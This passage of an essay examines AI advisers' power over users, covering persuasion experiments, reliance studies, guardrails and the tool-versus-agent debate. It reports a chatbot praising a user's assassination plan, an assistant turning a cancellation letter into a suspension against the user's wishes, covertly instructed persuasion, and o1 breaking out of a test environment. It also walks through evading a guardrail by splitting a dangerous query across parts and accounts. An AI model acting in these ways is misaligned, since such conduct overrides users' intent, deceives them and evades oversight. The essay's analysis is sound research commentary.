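Keeping the lane secret helps drivers only if the people who decide what to withhold want to save them time. A human-only rule leaves every decision to people, and some people are greedy, cruel or hungry for power. Critics object that the rule removes the danger of an AI with its own goals but gives the most dangerous people a better adviser. They worry about both an owner who shapes what millions of ordinary users hear and a user who wants help to do harm, and measures that restrain one often help the other.

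### Power without orders

Suppose the company that runs the heart patient's adviser earns a fee from hospital B. Of every 100 valve patients, 98 survive at hospital A, where the wait is fourteen weeks, and 96 survive at B, where the wait is three weeks. The company can steer her toward B without telling her to choose it. It can rank the hospitals by waiting time, which puts B at the top. It can limit the search to hospitals within 100 miles by default, so A appears only if she changes the setting. It can mention the 96 patients who live rather than the four who die. It can also make the adviser refuse to compare surgeons by name and cite privacy as the reason. Every statement she reads is true, so requiring the adviser to be honest would not prevent any of this.

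LawZero's design has the same weakness. Its predictor may be honest, but the company that runs it writes the scaffold and so decides what users see. The company could also leave unfavourable trials out of the training data, and the predictor's honest estimates would then be based on a biased selection. The proof by Bengio and colleagues assumes that nobody has selected the data in this way.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, explains how this power differs from a government's. People can disobey a law and risk the penalty, but a search engine, social network or chatbot can remove the option to disobey. In Meta's virtual world, for instance, the software stops users from invading one another's personal space. Lazar thinks that training a chatbot to refuse certain requests is power of the same kind, and that its real target is the user, though companies usually present it as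 a way to govern the model.

Lazar compares these systems to Iago, the go-between in Shakespeare's *Othello* who ruins people by controlling what they believe about each other. Iago could work on only a few people at a time. The owner of a chatbot can fit its answers to each user and also change them for everyone at once, much as Mark Zuckerberg once decided that Facebook should spread less polarising political content. Laws and customs also shape whole societies, but no single person can rewrite them at will. Owners don't control everything, however. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude on principles that overlapped and had no order of priority, which left much of the interpretation to the model. Lazar counts this as power that the model exercises.

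Lazar uses "intermediary" only for systems that connect people, so a program that only helps judges decide on bail is not an intermediary. The program's owner still has power, because a small change to the program could alter the advice received by every judge who uses it.

The company has this power even if it has never favoured hospital B. Under the republican standard, which Oberman takes from Philip Pettit, the power alone makes the patient less free. Lazar prefers to measure freedom by the risk of wrongful interference, because removing every possibility of it is impossible and trying to would be undesirable. An inspection that makes a slanted list unlikely therefore gives the patient more freedom by Lazar's standard, but the republican standard also requires that she have a way to stop the company from slanting it.

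### Experiments with slanted models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far a model instructed to take a side can shift people's opinions. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults across 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversations moved opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

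The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and more of those claims were false. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a model tuned in every way for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be false, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

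The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Honesty may therefore not limit an owner's influence, since a well-chosen set of true claims could persuade just as well.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* describes similar experiments on elections. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences moved a couple of points toward the model's candidate. The shift was small but larger than campaign advertisements usually achieve, and in many people it was still present a month later. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

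A writing assistant can influence people without openly arguing with them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one answer, and both their posts and their later survey answers moved toward it. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw, which may explain this shift.

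In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) tested more than 2,500 people on subjects such as the death penalty. The same arguments had more effect when an AI writing assistant suggested them than when they appeared as plain text. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, views moved almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had help from the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards removed the effect.

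Warnings have worked better in medicine. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told people how often a biased medical AI was wrong. People were less likely to follow its mistakes when the information stressed its risk of error rather than its accuracy. It may be easier to look out for a wrong recommendation than for a missing argument.

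### Eight weeks with a hidden agenda

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead let people use a chatbot more or less as they normally would. The 3,160 participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

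The hidden arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points in a referendum.

One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. The researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings, but 40 per cent of the participants still never encountered it. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose usual topics offered more openings received over twice as many of these arguments without being any more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. A company could push harder, though more people would then notice.

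Hidden slants can have more than a slight effect. The slanted writing assistants were also covert, and they moved people almost half a point on a five-point scale, about ten times as far as the hidden instruction did, though the issues and methods differed. A side test by Velez and colleagues also found an effect. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to praise social media in some of the conversations. Views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant seems to have more effect when people are already thinking about the subject.

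People who ask for advice are in that position. A company that wants to fill hospital B only has to wait for patients to ask about hospitals, while one that wants to sway an election has to wait for politics to come up. Only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The reassuring result about UBI therefore applies much better to covert political campaigns than to the heart patient's list.

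### Honest help for people who mean harm

Slanted advice serves the adviser's owner at the user's expense, but good advice is also a risk when it helps a dangerous user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". He later climbed into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason. LawZero's predictor would have no goal that flattering him would serve. But if he had asked it which of two plans was more likely to succeed, an honest answer could have helped him more than praise.

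Honesty alone does not prevent misuse. LawZero's theorem is about dangerous errors, so it doesn't cover a poisoner who only needs a correct answer. Anyone who controls the scaffold can also remove the guardrail and query the predictor directly.

If the guardrail stays in place, it can stop some of this. Suppose that when someone asks a certain chemical question, answering it raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. The log-odds rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, far above a threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail withholds the answer from everyone, although nearly all the people who ask are harmless. If every library already held the same facts, the answer would add little risk and the guardrail would release it. The guardrail therefore mostly blocks knowledge that people can't easily find elsewhere, which is also what makes a very capable adviser valuable.

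An attacker can try to get round this by splitting the question into ten parts. If each answer multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, it adds 0.41 to the log-odds and passes. A single answer containing all ten would fail, because it would multiply the odds by about 58 and add about 4.1 to the log-odds. The scaffold can give the guardrail a user's earlier questions, but this won't help if the attacker spreads them over several accounts or several companies' advisers. The guardrail also can't distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner if they type the same words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that technical measures alone can't deal with such risks, which also require laws and treaties.

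The people who define harm for the guardrail can misuse it too. A government could include public disorder in the definition, and the adviser would then refuse to tell people how to organise a protest.

### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

One way to weaken an owner is to have competing advisers. The patient could put her question to two companies and notice that one list leaves out hospital A. Rivals would also have a reason to expose each other's slants. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how much an accusation of bias matters. ChatGPT tried to correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28 per cent, so most of its influence survived. Those who saw the strongest message also argued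 back more. But the model was defending what most economists believe, so the accusation weakened advice that was probably sound. A rival could use the same tactic against an honest adviser.

Competition also corrects a slant only if people notice it and leave. In the eight-week experiment, people who used the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, but they used it about as much as the others used theirs. Competition also doesn't stop a dangerous user, who needs only one company with weak safeguards.

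Open weights go further, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of the published model instead of relying on the owner's version. A patients' charity, for example, could offer an adviser that ranks hospitals by survival. Publishing the weights won't necessarily reveal a slant, since the one about UBI came from an instruction given to the chatbot, not from the weights.

Open weights make people less dependent on any one owner, but they also make misuse harder to stop. Dangerous users can run the predictor without the guardrail, which is their main obstacle, and nobody can recall the copies. Small groups could also build their own persuasive advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, which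 matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o.

Audits are the best protection against a hidden slant, because the slant has to show up in the answers. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every month and compare the answers. If 3.4 per cent of conversations contain a hidden argument, a random sample of 100 has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. An auditor could still miss a slant aimed at only a few people. The auditor also needs a standard, and there is no neutral way to rank hospitals. Requiring the company to publish its ranking rule would help, because auditors could then check whether the company follows it. Auditors can also test a guardrail before release. But to catch misuse afterwards, somebody would have to read users' questions, and an owner could exploit what it learned from them.

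Public ownership would end the fee from hospital B, but it would give a government control over what the adviser tells everyone. Lazar argues that such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to people with the authority to use it. An elected government can claim that authority more easily than a company, but it needs courts or a parliament that can stop officials from changing the adviser's answers at will. A public owner could also license access to dangerous knowledge, as governments do with explosives. Licensing would help against private criminals, but it wouldn't stop the government from misusing the knowledge.

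Reisman proposed a duty of loyalty for personal AI tools, which would legally require the adviser's owner to serve the user's interests. If the company took the hospital's fee and the patient found out, she could sue it. But a completely loyal adviser would help the poisoner too. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty but may not help them commit a crime, and an adviser would need similar exceptions. Whoever wrote the exceptions would gain some of the power that the duty was supposed to take from owners.

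These conflicts are less severe than they look, because the two dangers mostly involve different questions. An adviser can give patients an honest list of heart hospitals and still refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, which few of them need to know. The law could publish a short list of subjects on which advisers must refuse, and require loyalty and outside audits for everything else. This would work less well in fields such as virology and computer security, where the same answer can help both attackers and defenders. It would also fail against an owner who kept an unguarded copy for private use, and was therefore a dangerous user as well as a powerful owner. Inspectors would have to examine how companies and governments use their own models as well as what they sell.

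### The same people with agents

Agents give owners and users the same kinds of power as advisers do, and they also carry out the work. The owner of a booking agent can send the patient to hospital B without showing her a list, and a criminal can give an agent a goal instead of asking for a plan. Agents also reduce the need for human helpers, who might refuse or go to the police.

Krook argues that this is true even of physical work, because agents can hire people through online job platforms without telling them the whole plan. A site called RentAHuman already lets agents offer people errands such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. Someone who does one errand may not know that it is part of a crime, and it may be unclear who is responsible. Krook's examples of crimes are hypothetical and RentAHuman is still experimental, but the site shows that an agent can get physical work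 done by people who don't knowingly support its plan.

A human criminal can also deceive helpers, and an adviser could tell him how. But under a human-only rule he has to find, instruct and pay each of them himself, which takes time and creates witnesses. The rule gives some protection against an AI's owner who wants to seize a government, since many people would have to know what they were doing. It does almost nothing to stop someone who lacks only the knowledge to commit a crime alone.

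## How far people follow AI advice

A human-only rule stops a bad plan only if somebody refuses to carry it out. The heart patient is free to reject the AI's list of hospitals, but this protects her only if she would do so when the list is bad. Since 2025, researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence from real conversations and experiments on how people use that freedom.

The share of advice that people follow is a poor measure of lost control, because following good advice is sensible. Suppose a patient would get 80 decisions in 100 right on her own, and an AI adviser would get 95 right. If she always follows its advice, she makes 5 mistakes instead of 20. There is more reason to worry if she follows its wrong answers as readily as its right ones, stops checking things she could easily check, or can no longer manage without it.

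*Who's in Charge?* counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Its example of a harmless loss is navigating by the stars, which people with GPS don't need to do. By this standard, a patient who never learns to read a heart scan loses nothing by trusting an AI that can, but a cardiologist who forgets how to read one is disempowered because she can no longer tell when the AI is wrong.

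### Automation bias before chatbots

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

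*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments from 2015, in which people trusted computers less than was rational, and from 2019, in which they trusted them too much. Expertise explains part of the difference. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which experienced radiologists more often ignored correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. In a study of three radiology departments, doctors in two stopped using the AI's results because weighing them against their own was too tiring.

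Most of these older systems gave a number, a warning or a fixed explanation. A chatbot also answers objections, and people ask it about their marriages as well as their medical scans.

### A million and a half conversations

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues released in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

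The researchers give the example of a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might press her to rank economic needs above nature, although she doesn't believe they matter more. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to each kind of harm.

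Two Claude models sorted the conversations. The smaller one removed those with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. In the moderate and severe cases, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret.

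| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for borrowed value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential for actions against the user's values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had adopted borrowed value judgements | None found |

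These rates are low, but if there were 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000. They also vary by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

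False beliefs usually arose because the AI confirmed what a user already suspected, for instance that colleagues and government agencies were spying on them. The AI seldom invented facts. When users gave up control of their actions, the AI most often wrote them a complete script. They asked what to say to a partner, accepted the text with little or no change and came back for the next message. Some later regretted this, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

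The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got higher approval than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values. People apparently notice that they regret sending a message more easily than they notice that they believe something false. A company that relied on ratings to detect problems would therefore miss false beliefs, which are the most common problem.

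In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward personal topics can't fully explain it. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, people were confiding more, or different people had started leaving ratings.

The study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and its main sample covers one week. It examines each conversation separately, so it can't track people over time or show what they did after a conversation ended. People who regretted the AI's advice but never told the chatbot would not be counted, which is why the researchers think they undercounted actual harm. The figures also don't give the share of people affected, since a few heavy users could account for many of the severe cases.

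The classifier may have pushed the numbers in the other direction. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would pass unless the human had chosen "severe". Mistakes especially distort the counts for rare categories. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, and a classifier that wrongly gave this label to one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false cases. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise, and the study is better evidence of what surrendering judgement looks like than of how often it happens.

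### Following advice for weeks, and following wrong advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group.

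People weren't much more careful when more was at stake. They reported following over 60 per cent of the advice that a classifier rated as high-stakes, and 62 per cent of people with the most severe problems followed the advice they were given. After two to three weeks, people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies.

The trial relied on people's own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. It also couldn't show whether people would reject bad advice, because they hardly got any. A filter flagged potentially harmful advice in 0.09 per cent of the AI's messages and replaced those messages before anyone saw them.

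Jones and colleagues tested bad advice. Psychology students answered 30 questions that people get wrong about half the time, on physics, probability, logic and facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students, twice with others, and never with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. In one version of the experiment, students learned the correct answer after every discussion, and in another they never did.

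Across four such experiments, with varying designs, people followed the advice this often:

| | Adviser with a good record | Adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| People did not | 38% | 48% |

The researchers treat the two figures in the bottom row as equal. Without the correct answers, people could not tell a reliable adviser from one that had misled them every time. Even with the answers, they sometimes followed a misleading adviser. In the first experiment, each student's last question was one they felt unsure about, and 61 per cent of them still adopted the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

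These students had little knowledge to help them with the puzzles, and the AI was instructed to persuade them and allowed to invent facts. An ordinary assistant that makes honest mistakes might be easier to resist, but its mistakes are harder to discover because its users aren't shown the right answers, as the students were.

People can also trust an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an AI or another person, or did not discuss it at all. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations were no different. This may be because people have firmer views about giving away money than about physics puzzles. Surveys of how much people trust AI are therefore weak evidence that it controls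 what they do.

### Sending what they didn't ask for

Even if the patient rejects the AI's advice and makes up her own mind, she can still lose control if she asks the AI to write the letter and doesn't read it closely. Yang (2026) tested this in *When History Overrides Intent*, an experiment with 360 people. Some of them told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an arrangement, but it wrote one that only suspended the arrangement. Of this group, 75 per cent sent the altered letter.

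This figure overstates how careless people were, because most of the senders no longer said they wanted to cancel and may have decided that suspension was better. But eleven people sent the suspension letter while still saying they wanted to cancel. The final click did not protect them, although a strict human-only rule would count it as a human act. When the assistant instead resisted the instruction openly, which at least alerts the user to the disagreement, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they wanted.

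The shortcuts people use to check AI output make such errors easier to miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests, and that an agent would do what its plan described. These shortcuts save time and often work, but a system can pass all of these checks and still be wrong.

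### Flattery that did less harm than expected

An AI that tends to agree with its users might push each of them further in the direction they already favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. People first reported which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

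The ordinary chatbot flattered people, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started out on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, they also became more accurate. The more flattering chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3 per cent of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

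Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it. In support of this, people who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than those who used it less. This should reassure anyone who fears that chatbots will trap people in their own opinions. It also confirms that advice changes decisions, which is the critics' main claim about tools and oracles. Here the changes were mostly harmless or useful because the information people received was mostly harmless or useful.

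People found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. This fits Oberman's assumption that an adviser loses a little approval when it cultivates reliance. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave higher ratings to the conversations most likely to mislead them, which suggests the opposite. The settings may explain the difference. Someone estimating her taxes for a bonus wants the right number, while someone asking whether her husband is to blame for a quarrel may want to hear yes. If so, short sessions would do more to remove the motive for manipulation in tax advice than in marriage advice.

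### What helps people judge for themselves

Telling people the correct answer has had the largest effect of any measure researchers have tried, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But somebody has to know the answer. A patient learns whether she chose a good hospital only after the operation, and even then a bad result may be due to bad luck. Some questions about careers, quarrels or politics never get a definite answer. A hospital could partly make up for this by mixing old cases with known outcomes among doctors' current ones, though doctors would have to spend time on patients who no longer need their help.

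Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard. A company competing for customers has little reason to offer such a design unless required to.

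Choosing before seeing the advice also doesn't guarantee independence. Wolczynski and colleagues had everyone choose first, and people who thought themselves poor at finance still switched to the AI's choice about 70 per cent of the time. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much choosing first helped.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, along with answers from an AI search engine. When the answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Such wording helps only if the system uses it for answers that are more likely to be wrong. LawZero's predictor would attach a probability to every statement, which would be more informative than a vague phrase if the user understands it and it is accurate.

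**Abstention.** Wolczynski and colleagues studied an AI that sometimes withholds advice. They gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it expected to help, and got no advice on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Neither group was told which answers were right. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people changed their answers to match it.

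| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance. The increase in the top row seems to come from preventing fatigue. Confident people who got advice every time accepted less of it over time and reported more mental effort than those who had an occasional break.

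All the advice was correct, so accepting more of it was an improvement. Accepting more bad advice would have done harm, and the experiment didn't test whether the breaks made people better at spotting errors. LawZero's guardrail would also withhold answers at times, and this result suggests that confident users might accept more of the answers it does release as a side effect, while everyone else would lose help they wanted.

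A second adviser could partly replace missing feedback, because when the two disagree, the patient knows that at least one is wrong. Suppose two advisers each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18 per cent of questions and are both wrong on 1 per cent. If both run on the same underlying model, they may both be wrong on nearly 10 per cent and hardly ever disagree. None of the recent experiments measured whether people make better choices with two AI advisers, and people who use two have to pay for and read twice as much.

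The case for keeping sessions short still rests on Oberman's mathematics. Experimenters have limited conversations to a few minutes for convenience, but they haven't compared short relationships with long ones. Someone would also have to enforce any limit on reliance, and Oberman notes that the institutions that would do this consist of people who use AI themselves. For example, an administrator who decides how many cases doctors must handle without AI may have relied on an AI's advice to choose the number.

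### Whether reliance grows

In Oberman's main example, a person begins by ignoring her adviser and gradually comes to depend on it. Jones and colleagues found instead that people relied heavily on the AI from the beginning, and relied on it less after seeing it make mistakes. In the first experiment, reliance rose from 80 to 95 per cent over four rounds when the advice was always right and people could see this, but this wasn't the general pattern. In the finance experiment, confident people accepted less of the correct advice as they gained practice.

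Being very ready to follow an AI's advice from the start is in some ways worse than becoming so gradually, because the adviser can influence the person from the first day, before it has done anything to win her trust. Short sessions wouldn't help her much if she began each one just as ready to follow the advice.

There are some hints that people follow AI advice more as they use AI for longer. In the British trial, people with more experience of chatbots were slightly more likely to follow the advice. But people who find AI useful both use it more and trust it more, so this doesn't show that experience made them more likely to follow it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Their perceptions of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated exposure, and much less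 with whether it knew anything about them. However, the study tested over-reliance only once, after the last session, and had no comparison group that went without AI.

Five days may be too short to detect a rise in reliance. In Oberman's example, each cultivating message closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to full reliance. If reliance didn't fade, one such message a day would raise it from 0 to about 0.05 in five days, which an experiment could easily miss, and to 0.97 in a year.

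The clearest sign of lasting change is in skill, which Oberman leaves out of his model. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the centres' workload may have changed, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. But patients depend on this skill whenever the AI is unavailable or wrong.

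The evidence therefore supports Oberman's premise that people can follow an adviser closely without noticing that it misleads them. It doesn't yet support his curve, and it can't show how much of people's reliance comes from the adviser encouraging it and how much from the adviser being right.

A study could do this by randomly assigning people to use an AI adviser every day, only on some days, or not at all for a year. Every month the researchers would insert a few answers they knew were wrong and count how many people noticed. They would also have everyone do the same task unaided. At the end they would take the AI away and measure how quickly people regained their independence. In Oberman's model this rate is fixed, although nobody has measured it. Some groups would get an adviser trained on approval and others an equally accurate one trained without it, to test whether training on approval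 makes a difference. Planting wrong answers in real medical care would be indefensible, but a hospital could use archived scans with known results without putting any patient at risk.

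## The case for letting AI act, and whether a limit could last

If a doctor would approve an AI's bad treatment plans as readily as its good ones, her approval takes time and protects nobody. Supporters of AI agents conclude that once an AI is more reliable than people, it should do the work itself. They can add that if agents could find a cancer drug in a month, and people with AI advice needed a year, some patients would die because of the eleven-month delay.

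### Nine times faster, or a hundred

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to beat tools. One is that agents are faster and cheaper. Suppose a task takes ten hours, including one hour in which a person checks and approves the work. If an AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, the approval still takes an hour. The whole task then takes about 65 minutes, which is about 9 times faster than before. If the AI also did the checking at the same speed, the task would take six minutes, which is 100 times faster.

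This is an instance of Amdahl's law from computer engineering. The step nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

| How much faster the AI does its share | Gain with an hour of human approval | Gain with six minutes of human approval | Gain if the AI also does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 53 times | 100 times |
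| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 92 times | 1,000 times |

If human approval takes an hour, the gain never reaches 10, however fast the AI becomes. The check removes about half of a slow AI's advantage and 99 per cent of a very fast one's, so the pressure to drop it grows as AI improves. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. While the overseer stays, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of decisions. A firm might replace the overseer with an AI that has worse judgement, because the gain in speed would outweigh the loss in quality.

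Requiring human approval also limits how many tasks get done. A person who works eight hours can approve eight of these tasks a day, while an agent that needs six minutes for each could finish 240 in 24 hours. Human-only action would be slower still, because people would also have to carry out every step.

But Amdahl's law also limits agents. If the heart patient has to wait three weeks for her operation, an hour spent approving the booking adds 0.2 per cent to the wait. A drug trial can't finish before the patients have had time to recover or fall ill. The middle column of the table also shows how much depends on how people check. They could approve a plan once, or examine only the steps that cost a lot or can't be undone. The argument from speed is therefore strong for trading, software and defence against hackers, but much weaker where the pace depends on bodies, buildings or crops.

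Gwern also thinks that people have only ever wanted advice as a means to something else. Drivers ask for directions because they want to arrive, and they would be happier to get there without driving. The heart patient wants the list of hospitals only as a way to get a working valve.

### Choosing what to look at

Gwern also argues that agents learn and think better because they choose what to look at. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works. They know that the highest dose works, and that every dose above the lowest effective one works too. If they must choose all their tests in advance, they need 999 to be sure of the answer. They need only ten if they can choose each test after seeing the last result, because they can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining doses each time.

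Real tests are noisier than this, but the advantage remains. Gwern notes that when researchers examine a medical trial's results as they arrive, they can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Neural networks gain in the same way when they focus on the relevant part of a text or spend longer on a hard question. A system can also choose which examples to train on, how to adjust its own training and what design its successor should have. In Gwern's view, all these choices take the same skill, so a system that has learned to act well will also be better at answering questions.

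Most of these choices stay inside the computer. A model does not act on the world when it gives more weight to one paragraph than another, so a human-only rule need not forbid that. The rule affects only the experiments, and people could run whichever test the AI suggests next. In the dose example, they would still need only ten tests, though they would have to do each one themselves. Much of the second argument therefore repeats the argument about speed.

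AI systems usually learn to choose well through reinforcement learning, which LawZero partly blames for unwanted goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online notes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that models become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. In one of its examples, OpenAI's model o1 broke out of a test environment to repair broken tests. Such episodes show initiative rather than a lasting goal, but they suggest that a company training a model for skill can produce more agency than it intended.

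### An agent can always behave as a tool

Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can decline to do anything except answer questions, and it then behaves exactly like a tool. Let *T* be the set of things a tool could do, *A* the set of things an agent could do, and *S* the score that each course of action earns. Since *T* is part of *A*,

max<sub>*A*</sub> *S* ≥ max<sub>*T*</sub> *S*

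The best agent therefore scores at least as well as the best tool. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. With limited training, extra options can make the best course of action harder to find.

The proof concerns ability, and the same reasoning gives the opposite result for safety:

min<sub>*A*</sub> *S* ≤ min<sub>*T*</sub> *S*

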